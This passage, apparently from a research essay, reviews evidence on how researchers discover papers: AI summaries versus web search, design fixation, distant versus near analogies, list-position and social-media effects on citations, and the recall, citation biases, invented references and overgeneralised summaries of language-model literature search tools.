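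In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad describes how the researchers randomly assigned people to learn about a topic by using a language model or by following links from a Google search. Participants could take as long as they liked, then wrote advice for a friend. Those who had used a model felt they had learned less and put less effort into the advice, which was shorter, less factual and more generic.

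According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article* (2025), 1,501 evaluators rated the model users' advice as less helpful, informative and trustworthy without knowing where it came from, and they were less willing to follow it.

The model might have given people worse information, so Melumad and Yun ran an experiment in which both groups saw the same facts. In another experiment, everyone used Google, but some people saw ordinary links and others saw an AI-written overview. People still learned less from the summaries, which suggests that people learn partly by finding and combining information themselves.

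As PsyPost notes, participants in the experiments received the same pay however good their advice was, so researchers with a stake in the result might behave differently. *The calculator analogy* describes four 2025 meta-analyses in which using language models in education was associated with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. These gains are compatible with the experimental results if students learn more by working through a problem with a model than by reading a finished answer.

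Shallow knowledge may be enough for someone scanning the literature. Melumad and Yun asked people to give practical advice, which takes more understanding than deciding whether to open a paper. Reading 100 abstracts is also more like following links than reading a model's answer, because the reader still has to compare separate sources. If a model condenses those abstracts into one page, it does the comparing for the reader and introduces some factual errors.

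Links to the papers would help only if people used them. In Melumad and Yun's experiment with about 800 people, ChatGPT supplied links with its answers, but only about one person in four clicked on any, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. Researchers presumably have more reason than paid participants to follow up a source, but a summary that seems complete may discourage them too.

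### A spill-proof cup with a straw

Turner and others who advise thinking first worry that a reader may remember other people's ideas too well. The classic evidence for this comes from design. In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith gave people problems such as designing a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people, or a disposable, spill-proof coffee cup. A control group received only the written brief. The other group also saw a picture of an example solution with deliberate faults. In the coffee cup problem, the brief ruled out straws and mouthpieces, but the example had both.

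People who had seen an example repeated more of its features than the control group did. According to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, this held across four problems. People copied the example's faults too, even when the instructions warned against them. Jansson and Smith concluded that the copying was unintentional, because nobody trying to follow the instructions would deliberately break them. Psychologists call this fixation, the tendency to reproduce features of examples when trying to invent something new.

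Why this happens is less clear. The question in *Exposure effects in design idea generation* is whether people unconsciously conform to an example or are just more likely to sample ideas related to it. People could get past an example by working longer if it only changes which ideas come to mind first, but more time might not help if it blocks other ideas.

Later findings also conflict on whether people can resist fixation. *Following the wrong footsteps* (2005) assigned 89 non-experts to see no example, a flawed example with its problems described, or the same kind of example with instructions to avoid those problems. The flawed example led people to copy it, but the instructions largely prevented this. Howard (2013), in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, reused three of Jansson and Smith's problems and found that teaching people about fixation reduced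 it.

These results give some support to Rohin Shah's view that critical readers can avoid most of the harm. But in the 2005 experiment, the instructions identified the faulty features. A researcher reading about an unsolved problem usually doesn't know which part of the standard approach is wrong, which makes that part much harder to avoid.

### When examples help

Examples can inspire people as well as cause fixation. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined the results of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples, and their ideas fell into fewer categories but were more novel. Examples seem to make people search a smaller range of ideas more thoroughly. The benefits were greatest when the examples were few and uncommon.

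The kind of example also matters. *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design* (Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes restrictive examples, which leave the usual idea of the object unchanged, from expansive ones, which give it an unexpected property. For a spill-proof cup, a tighter lid would be restrictive, while a drink that stays solid until someone bites it would be expansive. People who saw restrictive examples came up with less original solutions than people who saw expansive ones.

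If this applies to research, reading the five standard proposals for a problem would limit a newcomer's own ideas more than reading one unusual proposal. Reading groups that vote for the most popular paper would then be choosing the kind of example that helps least.

The loss of variety also matters more to a field than to one person. A researcher who needs a single good idea may accept ideas from fewer categories if those ideas are more novel. But if everyone in the field has seen the same example, they may all leave the same categories unexplored.

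### Near and far inspiration

Advocates of wide reading expect the best ideas to come from distant subjects. Chan, Dow and Schunn (2014) tested this in *Do The Best Design Ideas (Really) Come From Conceptually Distant Sources*, using a website where people propose solutions to social and environmental problems and cite the earlier posts that inspired them. For electronic waste, a near source might be a small scheme for reusing old electronics, and a far one might be edible food packaging.

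The researchers used a computer model of the topics in each text to measure how far the sources were from the problem. They studied hundreds of proposals for a dozen problems and counted a proposal as successful if experts shortlisted it. Proposals that cited sources did better than those that didn't, and nearer sources were associated with more success than distant ones. The pattern held across the problems. In the University of Pittsburgh's *Where’d You Get That Great Idea?*, the researchers advise people who need inspiration not to simply talk to random people or read unrelated things.

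Participants chose their own sources, so the study can't show that near sources caused the success. People who understood a problem well may have cited closer sources and also written better proposals. Expert panels may also prefer ideas that look practical. Still, Chan argues in *The Impact of Sources of Inspiration on the Genesis of Innovative Ideas* (2014) that much of the earlier evidence for distant sources was weaker because it came from short tasks, small samples and too few kinds of problem.

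Distant sources may take longer to prove useful. Chan and Schunn (2015) traced whole family trees of ideas on a similar platform and looked at how much each proposal's sources differed. Combining very different sources had no effect, on average, on the success of the proposal that combined them. Someone first had to turn the combination into something workable, and later proposals that built on such combinations tended to do better.

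Chan and Schunn (2014), in *The Impact of Analogies on Creative Concept Generation*, analysed a professional design team's brainstorming conversations. After a distant analogy, the team produced ideas faster, but each new idea was more similar than usual to the one before it. This also casts doubt on the idea that distant analogies produce sudden leaps. The analogies seem to have helped the team explore an area they were already in.

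These findings fit the citation studies better than they first appear to. The most successful papers in Uzzi and colleagues' study also drew mainly on conventional combinations, with a few unusual ones added. If an odd combination needs several rounds of development, that could explain why unusual papers often gain recognition late.

### Analogies in four laboratories

Dunbar, a psychologist, spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories and recorded their weekly meetings, where he found that many new ideas arose. He counted an analogy whenever a scientist used knowledge of one thing to explain or change an idea about another. Of the 99 analogies in 16 meetings, 40 compared things from the same organism, 57 compared things from different organisms, and only two drew on something outside biology, one of which compared a chance laboratory result to a monkey typing Shakespeare.

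Scientists used both of those distant analogies to explain something to colleagues, and neither led to a hypothesis. To form a new hypothesis, they tended to compare organisms. For example, someone studying an unknown gene in the malaria parasite might look at what a similar gene does in clams. Such comparisons are moderately distant, like the partly shared interests that made meetings most useful in Lane and colleagues' experiment.

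Dunbar also recorded how scientists found their analogies, which bears on how useful it is to remember skimmed papers. In 31 of the 57 comparisons between organisms, they searched a database for genes with similar sequences, so they didn't need to remember having read about the other gene. In 31 of the 40 comparisons within an organism, they recalled a specific case, but 22 of those cases were their own laboratory's earlier experiments. Overall, at most 15 of the 97 biological analogies came from recalling a particular experiment or paper from outside the laboratory.

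Most of the rest drew on general knowledge of how biological mechanisms work. Scientists may well have gained this knowledge by reading, but probably over years of study rather than from isolated abstracts. Biologists could also use the database to match genes by their sequences, whereas a researcher with a vaguely defined conceptual problem may not know what to search for.

The scientists rarely remembered these analogies when Dunbar interviewed them after the meetings. Their accounts of where an idea came from could therefore omit the ordinary comparisons that produced it and include a vivid one they used later to explain it. Dunbar cites historians who doubt two of the most famous stories of this kind, Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system and Kekulé's comparison of benzene to a snake.

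Dunbar studied successful laboratories in one fast-moving science, and four meetings from each is a small sample. A rare distant analogy could matter more than dozens of ordinary ones. But if distant analogies were a regular source of new hypotheses, he should have found at least a few.

### How long to think before reading

The fixation experiments tested how seeing solutions to a problem affects people who are trying to solve that same problem. These experiments give little reason to avoid skimming economics or neuroscience before working on an alignment problem. Whether to read before or after attempting the problem matters mainly for papers that propose answers to it, especially the standard answers.

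For those papers, a short attempt beforehand is a sensible precaution. A researcher who spends an hour writing down several different approaches will still have them on the page after reading someone else's. Jansson and Smith's experiment doesn't test this directly, because its control group never saw the example and nobody else tried the problem before seeing it. The short time this takes is as much a reason to do it as the evidence for fixation.

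The evidence for avoiding the literature for months is much weaker. Seeing examples made people's ideas more novel on average, and a researcher who avoids reading loses this benefit as well as the time existing work could have saved. Longer solitary work may be more useful for the purpose Wentworth describes, learning enough about a problem to appreciate the solution.

Design tasks are also a poor model for months of research. Participants in a typical fixation experiment sketch ideas, for a coffee cup for example, in a single session. They don't build the cup and find out that it leaks. Researchers can test their ideas, and the results often surprise them. In four meetings at one of the laboratories Dunbar studied, scientists discussed 40 results they had made predictions about, and 18 were unexpected. Ten of the 18 contradicted the scientists' hypotheses, and eight of those ten led to new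 hypotheses.

Colleagues also caught mistakes. After one researcher drew 11 conclusions about how HIV works, the rest of the group restricted, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them. Someone who has copied a flaw from an old paper has a fair chance of discovering it in a laboratory like this. But months of work can also make people more attached to an approach, an effect that an hour-long experiment can't measure. People who work alone on theory, with no experiments to reveal their mistakes, have the most reason to write down their own ideas first.

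## How search engines, feeds and votes narrow what a reader sees

Researchers in one field often see the same papers because they rely on the same search engines, mailing lists and social media accounts. The order in which these tools show papers can change what people read. Votes can too, whether in a reading group or on a forum that shows the highest-scoring posts first.

### How a small lead grows

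Search engines and feeds put papers that have already attracted clicks, citations or votes at the top of their lists. Most readers are short of time and choose from the top, and their clicks and later citations help keep the same papers there. A paper that got ahead by luck can therefore stay ahead of an equally good one listed further down.

Haque and Ginsparg (2009) cite an analysis of search logs in which the chance of a click on a result was proportional to r^−1.63, where r is the result's rank. By this formula, the first result gets about three times as many clicks as the second and 43 times as many as the tenth.

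Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, worked out how much luck matters in a simple case, a shop with two products, A and B. Without recommendations, each customer would buy A with probability p. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and customers follow the recommendation with probability r. If A stays ahead, its long-run share of sales is:

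p(1 − r) + r

If B stays ahead, A's share is only p(1 − r).

Suppose customers choosing between two products would pick product A 55% of the time on their own, but follow 75% of recommendations. A's share of sales then settles at about 89% or about 14%, depending on which product sells well early on. A stronger preference is harder to overturn. If customers would pick A 90% of the time and follow only 25% of recommendations, A always wins, with about 93% of sales. Similarly, a feed could send most readers to either of two papers of nearly equal merit.

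### Reading as much but covering less

A group can cover less of the literature even if nobody in it reads less. In an invented example, 100 readers each see 10 of 1,000 papers. If they choose at random, each reader has a 99% chance of missing a given paper, and the chance that all of them miss it is 0.99^100, or 36.6%. Together, they can expect to see about 634 papers.

Now suppose a feed shows everyone the same 50 papers first. Each reader takes 8 papers from those 50 and picks the other 2 at random from the remaining 950. The group will almost certainly see all 50 popular papers, but only about 181 of the others. That makes about 231 papers in all, a fall of nearly two thirds.

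No reader could detect this from their own reading. Each has still seen ten papers, perhaps on as many subjects as before.

### A day at the top of the list

Haque and Ginsparg counted the citations that 23,165 astrophysics papers posted to arXiv from 2002 to 2004 had received by 2008. Papers listed first in arXiv's daily announcements had a median 83% higher than papers lower down, even though a paper's position lasts only one day. At the time, arXiv listed new papers in roughly the order they arrived, with full abstracts, and readers had to scroll to get past the first two.

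Part of that gap came from authors' choices, because some submitted just after the daily deadline to get the top place in the next announcement. Papers submitted in the first ten minutes after the deadline had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for papers submitted more than half an hour after it. The authors who aimed for the top place seem to have had a good idea of which papers would do well.

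To isolate the effect of visibility, Haque and Ginsparg looked at papers that reached the top of the daily list by accident, for example because few people had submitted early that day. In astrophysics, these papers still had a median citation count 44% higher than papers lower down. In two areas of high-energy physics, it was 38% and 71% higher. Only 147 astrophysics papers reached first place by accident, so the size of the boost is uncertain. The evidence is firmer for the first three places together, where accidental papers had a median of 12 citations, compared with 9 for papers in positions 10 to 40.

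Being near the end of a list can also help a paper. Haque and Ginsparg (2010) report in *Last but not Least* that, in two branches of theoretical high-energy physics, papers near the end gained almost as much as those near the beginning, while papers in the middle lost out.

An economics mailing list provides a cleaner test, because authors had no practical way to aim for the top of the list. Every Monday, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, emails its new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. The order used to depend on when staff finished their checks, which made it close to random. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues found that papers listed first received about 33% more views, 29% more downloads and 27% more citations.

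The true gain in citations could be anywhere from close to zero to above 50%. The effect on views is much clearer, and it was only slightly weaker among subscribers with university email addresses, so professional interest does little to reduce it. It also appeared larger in long emails. First place brought 39% more views when the email listed more than 20 papers, and 30% more when it listed fewer. The last paper in the email also got some extra views and downloads.

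Feenberg and colleagues think the best explanation for this pattern is skimming, in which readers look at a few prominent places on the list, then run out of time or get interrupted. Neither arXiv nor the NBER ordered these lists by popularity, so the early lead came from position alone. A search engine that ranks papers by citations could then widen that lead.

### When readers can see what others chose

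Showing readers how popular each paper is can narrow what they choose to read, even if the list is in random order and they see every abstract. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, tested this with 1,000 AI agents in ten communities of 100, each agent a fresh call to the same OpenAI language model. The agents received the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular articles that the American Economic Review published in 2025, and chose which to read in full. In five communities, each agent could also see how many earlier members had chosen each paper.

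Agents who saw these counts chose 14.3 papers on average, compared with 17.3 for the others. Together they covered 73 papers instead of 90. Their choices were also more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.844 instead of 0.753. The coefficient is 0 when every paper gets equal attention and close to 1 when a few papers get nearly all of it. The difference in concentration remained when Chupilkin randomly removed choices until every community had the same total, so shorter reading lists don't explain it.

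The two groups ranked the papers in nearly the same order, so the counts mostly strengthened existing favourites. But luck could matter too. In a second experiment with communities of ten agents, Chupilkin gave five votes to randomly selected papers before any agent had chosen. Agents then chose those papers 60% of the time, compared with 14% for papers without a head start.

Five votes is a very large head start in a community of ten. Copies of one model probably also have more similar tastes than human readers do, and they don't have to spend time reading what they choose. The experiment shows that visible counts can cause this kind of narrowing, but its figures are a poor guide to how strongly people would respond.

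### Recommendations can widen choice or narrow it

Many online shops use collaborative filtering, which finds customers with similar histories and recommends what they bought. Fleder and Hosanagar simulated 50 customers and 50 products to see how such systems affect the variety of sales. At first, each customer knew about many mainstream products and a few that suited their tastes. A recommendation made the customer aware of a product and temporarily more likely to buy it.

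| What the shop recommends | Average Gini coefficient of sales |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 |
| The product most popular with similar customers | 0.81 |
| The same, but marking down products that are popular with everyone | 0.74 |
| The five best sellers | 0.85 |
| The product with median sales | 0.61 |

With the version that gave popular products less weight, the average customer bought 1.83 different products instead of 1.67, but sales became more concentrated in 83% of the runs. Customers discovered products that were new to them but that other people had already bought. This is why a feed can broaden what individuals read while the field as a whole reads more narrowly.

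Whether a recommender narrows choice also depends on what it replaces. Both kinds of collaborative filtering produced less concentrated sales than a best-seller list. A personalised feed may therefore be an improvement for a researcher who used to read only the month's most-cited papers, but someone who gives up arXiv's complete daily listing for it will probably see a less varied selection.

Sales also became slightly more varied when the recommender gave less weight to popular products and only informed customers about a product without making it more tempting. A strong desire for variety among customers had a similar effect. Researchers seldom need to read the same paper twice, so the most relevant version may be the one in which customers never bought the same product twice. In that version, the standard recommender still concentrated sales, but the one that gave less weight to popular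 products could spread them out.

These results come from a model, and real shops may behave differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whom Fleder and Hosanagar cite, found that a company's online sales were slightly more varied than its offline sales. Search tools and recommendations may have contributed, but they didn't separate the effects of these tools from other differences between online and offline selling.

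Concentration can benefit the individual. In the simulation, weak recommendations helped customers find products closer to their tastes, but strong ones led them to accept a worse match because it was recommended.

### The dispute over online journals

Evans (2008), in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, found that as more journal issues went online, authors cited newer articles and spread their citations over fewer journals and articles, even though they could reach far more of the literature. The study combined a database of 34 million articles with records of when journals became available online. Evans's explanation is that online searches and links quickly lead researchers to prevailing opinion. That makes research more efficient, but may also make scientists agree too soon.

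Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007*, replied that citations had instead become less concentrated overall during the period they studied, and that the share of papers nobody cited had fallen. They also pointed to evidence that researchers were citing older work than before. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, also found falling concentration, mainly because fewer papers went uncited. They attribute this drop in uncited papers to the growing importance of research from Asia and Europe.

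Both sides could be right. Evans related citations to the online availability of journals, while the critics tracked the total, which also depends on how many people write papers and how many references they include. If the number of readers in the earlier illustration doubles to 200, the number of papers that at least one of them sees rises from about 231 to 377, even though the feed does not change. Without the feed, the 200 readers would together see about 866.

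Search tools could therefore have a narrowing effect even if the share of uncited papers falls. But such a fall is strong evidence against the claim that science as a whole builds on a shrinking part of its literature.

### Machine-learning papers on social media

Many machine-learning researchers find new papers through a few popular accounts on X. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied over 8,000 papers shared by two of these accounts, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. The accounts shared half of the papers within a day of release. The researchers matched each paper with another from the same year and venue, on a similar topic and by authors of similar prominence. Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

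The two may be good at spotting papers that would have done well anyway. Weissburg and colleagues tried to control for this by using peer-review scores as a measure of quality, since a post on X shouldn't change how reviewers rate a paper. The estimated effect of sharing shrank but stayed above zero. However, only 939 of 7,222 pairs had review scores, and these can miss other things that attract citations, such as a fashionable topic or a famous laboratory.

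Randomised trials in other fields have found much less. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) asked 11 scientists with large followings to post about 110 randomly chosen life-science papers, and compared these with 440 others from the same journals. In the five journals with download data, the promoted papers got 3.9 times as many downloads as the others on the day of the post and 2.6 times as many the next day. Three years later they had 7% or 12% more citations, depending on the database, a difference that chance could easily explain.

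Two smaller trials also found no gain in citations. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* covered 177 articles and found that a single post from the journal's account made no detectable difference to downloads either. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* covered 162 articles and found that promotion raised a score for online attention, but not the number of people who saved a paper in their reference manager.

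Branch and colleagues also review earlier trials, whose results conflict. In one, an intensive campaign of press releases, graphics and posts on several sites promoted 24 papers in a headache journal and was followed by 11% to 19% more citations. None of these trials included machine learning papers. Machine learning researchers use X more heavily and may act on a new paper within weeks. The two popular accounts probably influence what the field reads, but by less than the gap in median citations suggests.

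### Ways round the filter

In September 2015, after Feenberg and colleagues reported their findings, the NBER began to randomise the order of papers in its emails. Random order stops any kind of paper from having a regular advantage. But if all subscribers get the same order, one paper still comes first for everyone each week, so a different order for each reader would be better. Writing for VoxEU, Feenberg and colleagues also suggest taking the known bias into account when ordering the list. An organiser could use this to put neglected papers in the most visible places.

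*Bursting Scientific Filter Bubbles* (Portenoy, Radensky and colleagues, 2021) describes Bridger, a tool that recommends unfamiliar authors. Ordinary recommenders look for papers that are similar overall, whereas Bridger extracts the tasks, methods and resources mentioned in each author's papers and compares each type separately. This lets it find authors who work on tasks similar to the user's, then rank highest those whose methods differ most.

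Twenty computer scientists compared profiles of authors chosen by Bridger and by an existing recommender, with the names hidden, and ticked any papers, tasks, methods or other items that seemed both valuable and new. More participants favoured Bridger's suggestions overall, though the existing recommender did slightly better when Portenoy and colleagues counted only ticks for papers. The researchers Bridger suggested also came from more distant communities, with fewer citations and publication venues in common with the user.

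The interviews suggest why it is hard to interest readers in papers from distant fields. One participant turned down a paper on diagnosing disease from medical images because entering that field would take too much work, but became interested when they saw the same problem listed as a task. Another worried that they wouldn't recognise a useful algorithm from theoretical computer science. A one-line description of the problem may therefore introduce a distant field better than a title full of unfamiliar terms. The study measured interest during a single session, so it doesn't show whether any of the suggestions led to research.

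Readers can also sample papers without a special tool, by taking a complete list, such as a month of arXiv titles in one category, and picking 20 with a random number generator. If each of the 100 readers in the illustration replaced four of the eight popular papers with random picks from the other 950, the group's coverage would rise from about 231 papers to 496.

Reading a random sample of papers benefits the field more than the reader. Each reader replaces four papers that other people found worth reading with four that may be useless to them, so a small random sample is easier to justify than a large one.

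Another simple method is to follow citations backwards, from a paper to the works in its reference list, which is how Hastings found the 2018 paper on training GANs. A reference list doesn't change with the week's popular posts, and its author usually had a reason to include each work. But a paper with 100 citations appears in 100 times as many reference lists as a paper with one, so someone who follows references at random will mostly arrive at well-known work, as Evans's explanation would predict. Following up some references they don't recognise can help a reader escape the filter.

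## How language models sort papers, and where they err

A language model can go through far more abstracts than a person can, and it doesn't have to rank them by popularity. A researcher describes a problem in ordinary sentences and gets back a short list of papers, with a reason to read each one. However, a useful paper can drop out at several stages of this filtering.

### From request to report

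Suppose a researcher asks how to detect AI systems that earn high scores without doing the intended task. Current tools typically handle such a request in the following steps, though not every tool uses all of them.

1. The researcher writes the request, sometimes adding notes or a few papers as examples.
2. A language model turns the request into several searches, which engineers call query expansion. It might try "reward hacking", "specification gaming" and "Goodhart's law", because authors use different names for much the same problem.
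3. A keyword search finds papers that contain those words, giving extra weight to rare ones. It misses papers that use none of them.
4. An embedding search looks for similar meanings instead. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts about similar things get similar lists. The tool compares the embedding of the search with those of all the papers in its library.
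5. The tool follows citations from the most promising papers, both to the works they cite and to later works that cite them.
6. A language model reads each candidate's title and abstract and scores its relevance to the request.
7. The model summarises the best candidates, and the tool presents them in order.

A common measure of how similar two embeddings a and b are is the cosine of the angle between them:

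similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / 25, or 0.96. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

In *ScholarQuest*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used most of these steps to work out the right answers for a set of test searches. They rewrote each request ten ways, took the top ten results for each version from several search engines, and followed citations up to two steps. Language models then scored each abstract as a mismatch, a partial match or a strict match. Three experts rechecked 450 of the scores and agreed with 129 of 150 strict matches. They found one strict match among 150 papers scored as mismatches.

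Some tools search and filter papers in repeated rounds. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LITERAS, a medical search tool that divides the work among four AI agents. One plans the keywords, one searches, one filters and ranks the articles, and the last starts another round if too few articles pass.

### How much they find

Researchers test these tools with two measures:

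recall = useful papers returned / all useful papers

precision = useful papers returned / all papers returned

A tool that returns its whole library has perfect recall but very low precision, while returning a single relevant paper gives it perfect precision even if it missed a hundred others.

Pan and colleagues ran 1,111 computer science searches. The best complete system, PaperScout, had a recall of 35%, compared with about 10% for Google Scholar. The precision of its first 25 results ranged from 14% for requests about comparisons between methods to 37% for requests about a particular method. On a separate set of 100 searches whose answers researchers had checked more thoroughly, the language model GPT-5.6-Sol reached a recall of 65% after gathering about 1,100 candidates per search. Its first 50 results contained 33% of the right papers, so a reader who stopped there would have missed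 about half of the right papers it found.

These figures may overstate how well the tools perform. Pan and colleagues built the answer lists with similar searches, so a tool isn't penalized for missing a relevant paper that those searches also missed.

Their requests also state fairly clearly what a matching paper contains, which a reader looking for ideas can't do. For *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 184 researchers which earlier papers had advanced their projects or could have done so. They then gave each system a project's question as it stood before the main findings and had it pick out those papers from about 191,000.

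The best embedding search put 48% of the credited papers in its first 20 results. AI agents that could search repeatedly reached 42%, although they used an embedding search as a tool. Even Claude Fable 5.1, which may have seen the finished projects during training, reached only 51%.

Similarity to the question was a poor guide to which papers researchers credited. The papers they had considered and rejected were at least as similar to it, and about half of the credited papers came from outside the project's subject area. Letting an agent read beyond the abstracts changed recall by at most four percentage points. The agents mainly struggled to know what to search for, and reading the papers already on the list more carefully couldn't fix that.

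Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inspire*, found the same weakness with 476 open problems. They removed the eventual solution from each description and let models search only papers from at least three months before the solution appeared. The best model, Claude Opus 5, recovered 21.5% of the useful earlier work when allowed to submit ten papers per problem. For 17% of the problems, its searches turned up no useful papers. All the models lost more useful papers by failing to find them than by later discarding them or ranking them badly.

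Ding and colleagues counted a paper as useful only if the later solution cited it. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating human reference lists as the truth, partly because people tend to cite within their own networks. In Kim and colleagues' study, the finished papers didn't cite 44% of the works that researchers credited on questions about particular subfields. A test based on citations gives a tool no credit for finding such works.

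### Recognising a distant idea

Language models do much better when they are given a distant paper than when they have to find it. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, collected 1,300 cases in which a paper had used an idea from another topic. In one case, work on diffusion models, which can generate images, drew on a physics paper about moving a system from one equilibrium state to another. For each case, the system being tested had to rank the source of the idea among 150 decoys, many of which looked more relevant.

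The best existing search methods put the right paper in the top ten 26% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. A language model that compared the abstracts did so 81% of the time, and ranked the right paper first 58% of the time. Jung and colleagues had also used language models to decide which papers counted as right, which may have favoured the model that did the ranking. After training on about 10,600 similar cases, one embedding model reached 70%, so the low scores aren't inherent to embeddings.

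For distant ideas, it may therefore be better to have a model judge every abstract on a fixed list than to let it search. But the top ten of 151 papers is the top 6.6%, and the same share of the roughly 11,400 papers a library gains each month would be about 750, far more than anyone wants to check. The decoys were deliberately hard, so a shorter shortlist might be enough for an ordinary list.

### A filter with good recall

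The numbers in this example are invented. A model sorts 1,000 abstracts, of which 20 would be useful to the reader. It selects 90% of the useful papers from the reader's own field, 40% of the useful papers from other fields, and 5% of the 980 papers that would not be useful.

| Useful papers | In the list | Expected to pass | Expected to be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the reader's field | 15 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
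| From outside it | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| All | 20 | 15.5 | 4.5 |

The filter's overall recall is 15.5 / 20, or 77.5%, but it misses three of the five papers from outside the field, the ones a reader scanning for surprises wants most. It also wrongly shortlists 49 of the other 980 papers, so the shortlist contains about 65 papers and has a precision of 24%.

A first pass of 7.5 minutes on each of those 65 papers takes about 8 hours. Reading all 1,000 abstracts at 2 minutes each would take 33 hours, and the reader would still need to look more closely at the promising papers. They would also miss some useful ones, since nobody judges 1,000 abstracts perfectly. For most people the filter is clearly worth using.

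The reader never sees the rejected papers, though, so it is hard to notice when the filter drops a useful one. Checking a random 100 of them would take 3 hours and 20 minutes and would turn up, on average, about half a useful paper. This is a slow way to rescue papers, but a reader who does it occasionally can find out what kind of paper the filter tends to drop.

### What models cite without searching

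A chatbot with search turned off recommends papers that it learned about in training. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested which papers models choose in this situation. They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing and removed the sentences containing citations, one at a time. They showed six models the sentences on either side, the section heading, the paper's title and the number of works cited in the missing sentence. Each model then had to name that many real papers and write a replacement sentence.

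Another model labelled each original and replacement sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or just mentioning it. Contrasting sentences include disagreements and comparisons with a rival method. They made up 19% of the sentences people wrote, and 11% to 17% of those written by each of the six models. When the original was contrasting, the models' replacements were also contrasting only 35% to 51% of the time, and were supporting 13% to 31% of the time. Three human annotators saw the same shift in a small sample, so it doesn't come only from the labelling model.

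The models also chose older and better-known papers than people did. In supporting sentences, where the difference in popularity was greatest, one model's choices had about 4.5 times as many citations as the works people cited. In contrasting sentences, where people tend to cite recent work, the models' choices were 1.6 to 3.3 years older. Liu and colleagues report that earlier studies by Algaba and colleagues, including *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), also found that models broadly follow human citation habits but favour highly cited papers more than people do.

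The models cited researchers from further outside the citing authors' circle of collaborators than people did. Liu and colleagues counted the co-authorship steps between citing and cited authors in a network of 2.1 million researchers. The average was 3.4 steps for people and between 3.65 and 3.89 for the models. Self-citations and citations of direct collaborators made up 7% to 10% of people's citations, but no more than 1.6% of any model's. The researchers could trace only about a quarter of people's citations through the network, so these figures mostly describe well-connected authors.

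A reader who takes such suggestions may therefore find papers from outside their own circle, but mostly ones that are already widely known. They will also see less of the disagreement in a field, which matters to anyone checking whether an idea has already failed.

The six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are no longer the newest, and they worked without search in the main experiment. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search for 599 of the sentences, about 10% of its replacements were contrasting, almost the same as without search, compared with a third of the human-written originals in that sample. This test covered the tone of the sentences, so it doesn't show whether search led GPT-5.1 to choose newer or less famous papers.

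### References that don't exist

Models can also invent references. Liu and colleagues examined 200 suggestions they had failed to match to a database, 100 from each of two models. For GPT-5.1, 28 were invented and 51 were real works with garbled titles. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, 73 were invented and 24 were garbled. If those samples are typical of the unmatched suggestions, about 8% of all GPT-5.1's suggestions and 44% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's were invented.

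Some invented references get into published work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were invented. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examined 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Those 53 were about 1% of the accepted papers, and each had passed review by three to five people. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-processing conferences over 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

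A triage tool avoids much of this problem if it takes titles and links from a database instead of having the model write them. An invented paper also does little harm when a reader is choosing what to skim, because they can discover the mistake with one click.

### Summaries that claim too much

A summary that overstates a real paper is harder to catch. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 100 medical articles with summaries by people and by language models. They looked for generalised conclusions, such as "the drug reduces pain" where a study had shown this only for the patients tested.

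The odds that a model's summary contained a generalised conclusion were 6.7 times the odds for the article itself, and 4.9 times the odds for a summary written by a person. The summaries written by people didn't differ significantly from the articles. If 20% of articles contained a generalised conclusion, for example, the odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 6.7 would give a probability of about 63%, which is about three times as high, not 6.7 times.

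Peters and Chin-Yee tested models such as GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT-4o, which are several generations old, so the degree of overstatement may have changed. Overstatement probably does little harm when a reader only wants to know what a paper is about. It does more harm if the reader remembers the summary's claim and builds on it without opening the paper. People also learn less from such summaries than from following links themselves.

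A report can mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, point out that what an agent finds first affects what it searches for next, what it opens and when it stops. They gave two small, older models the same medical studies in different orders. When the studies supporting one side of the question came first instead of those supporting the other, the average verdict of the studies the models opened changed by 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1.

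### Asking for the unexpected

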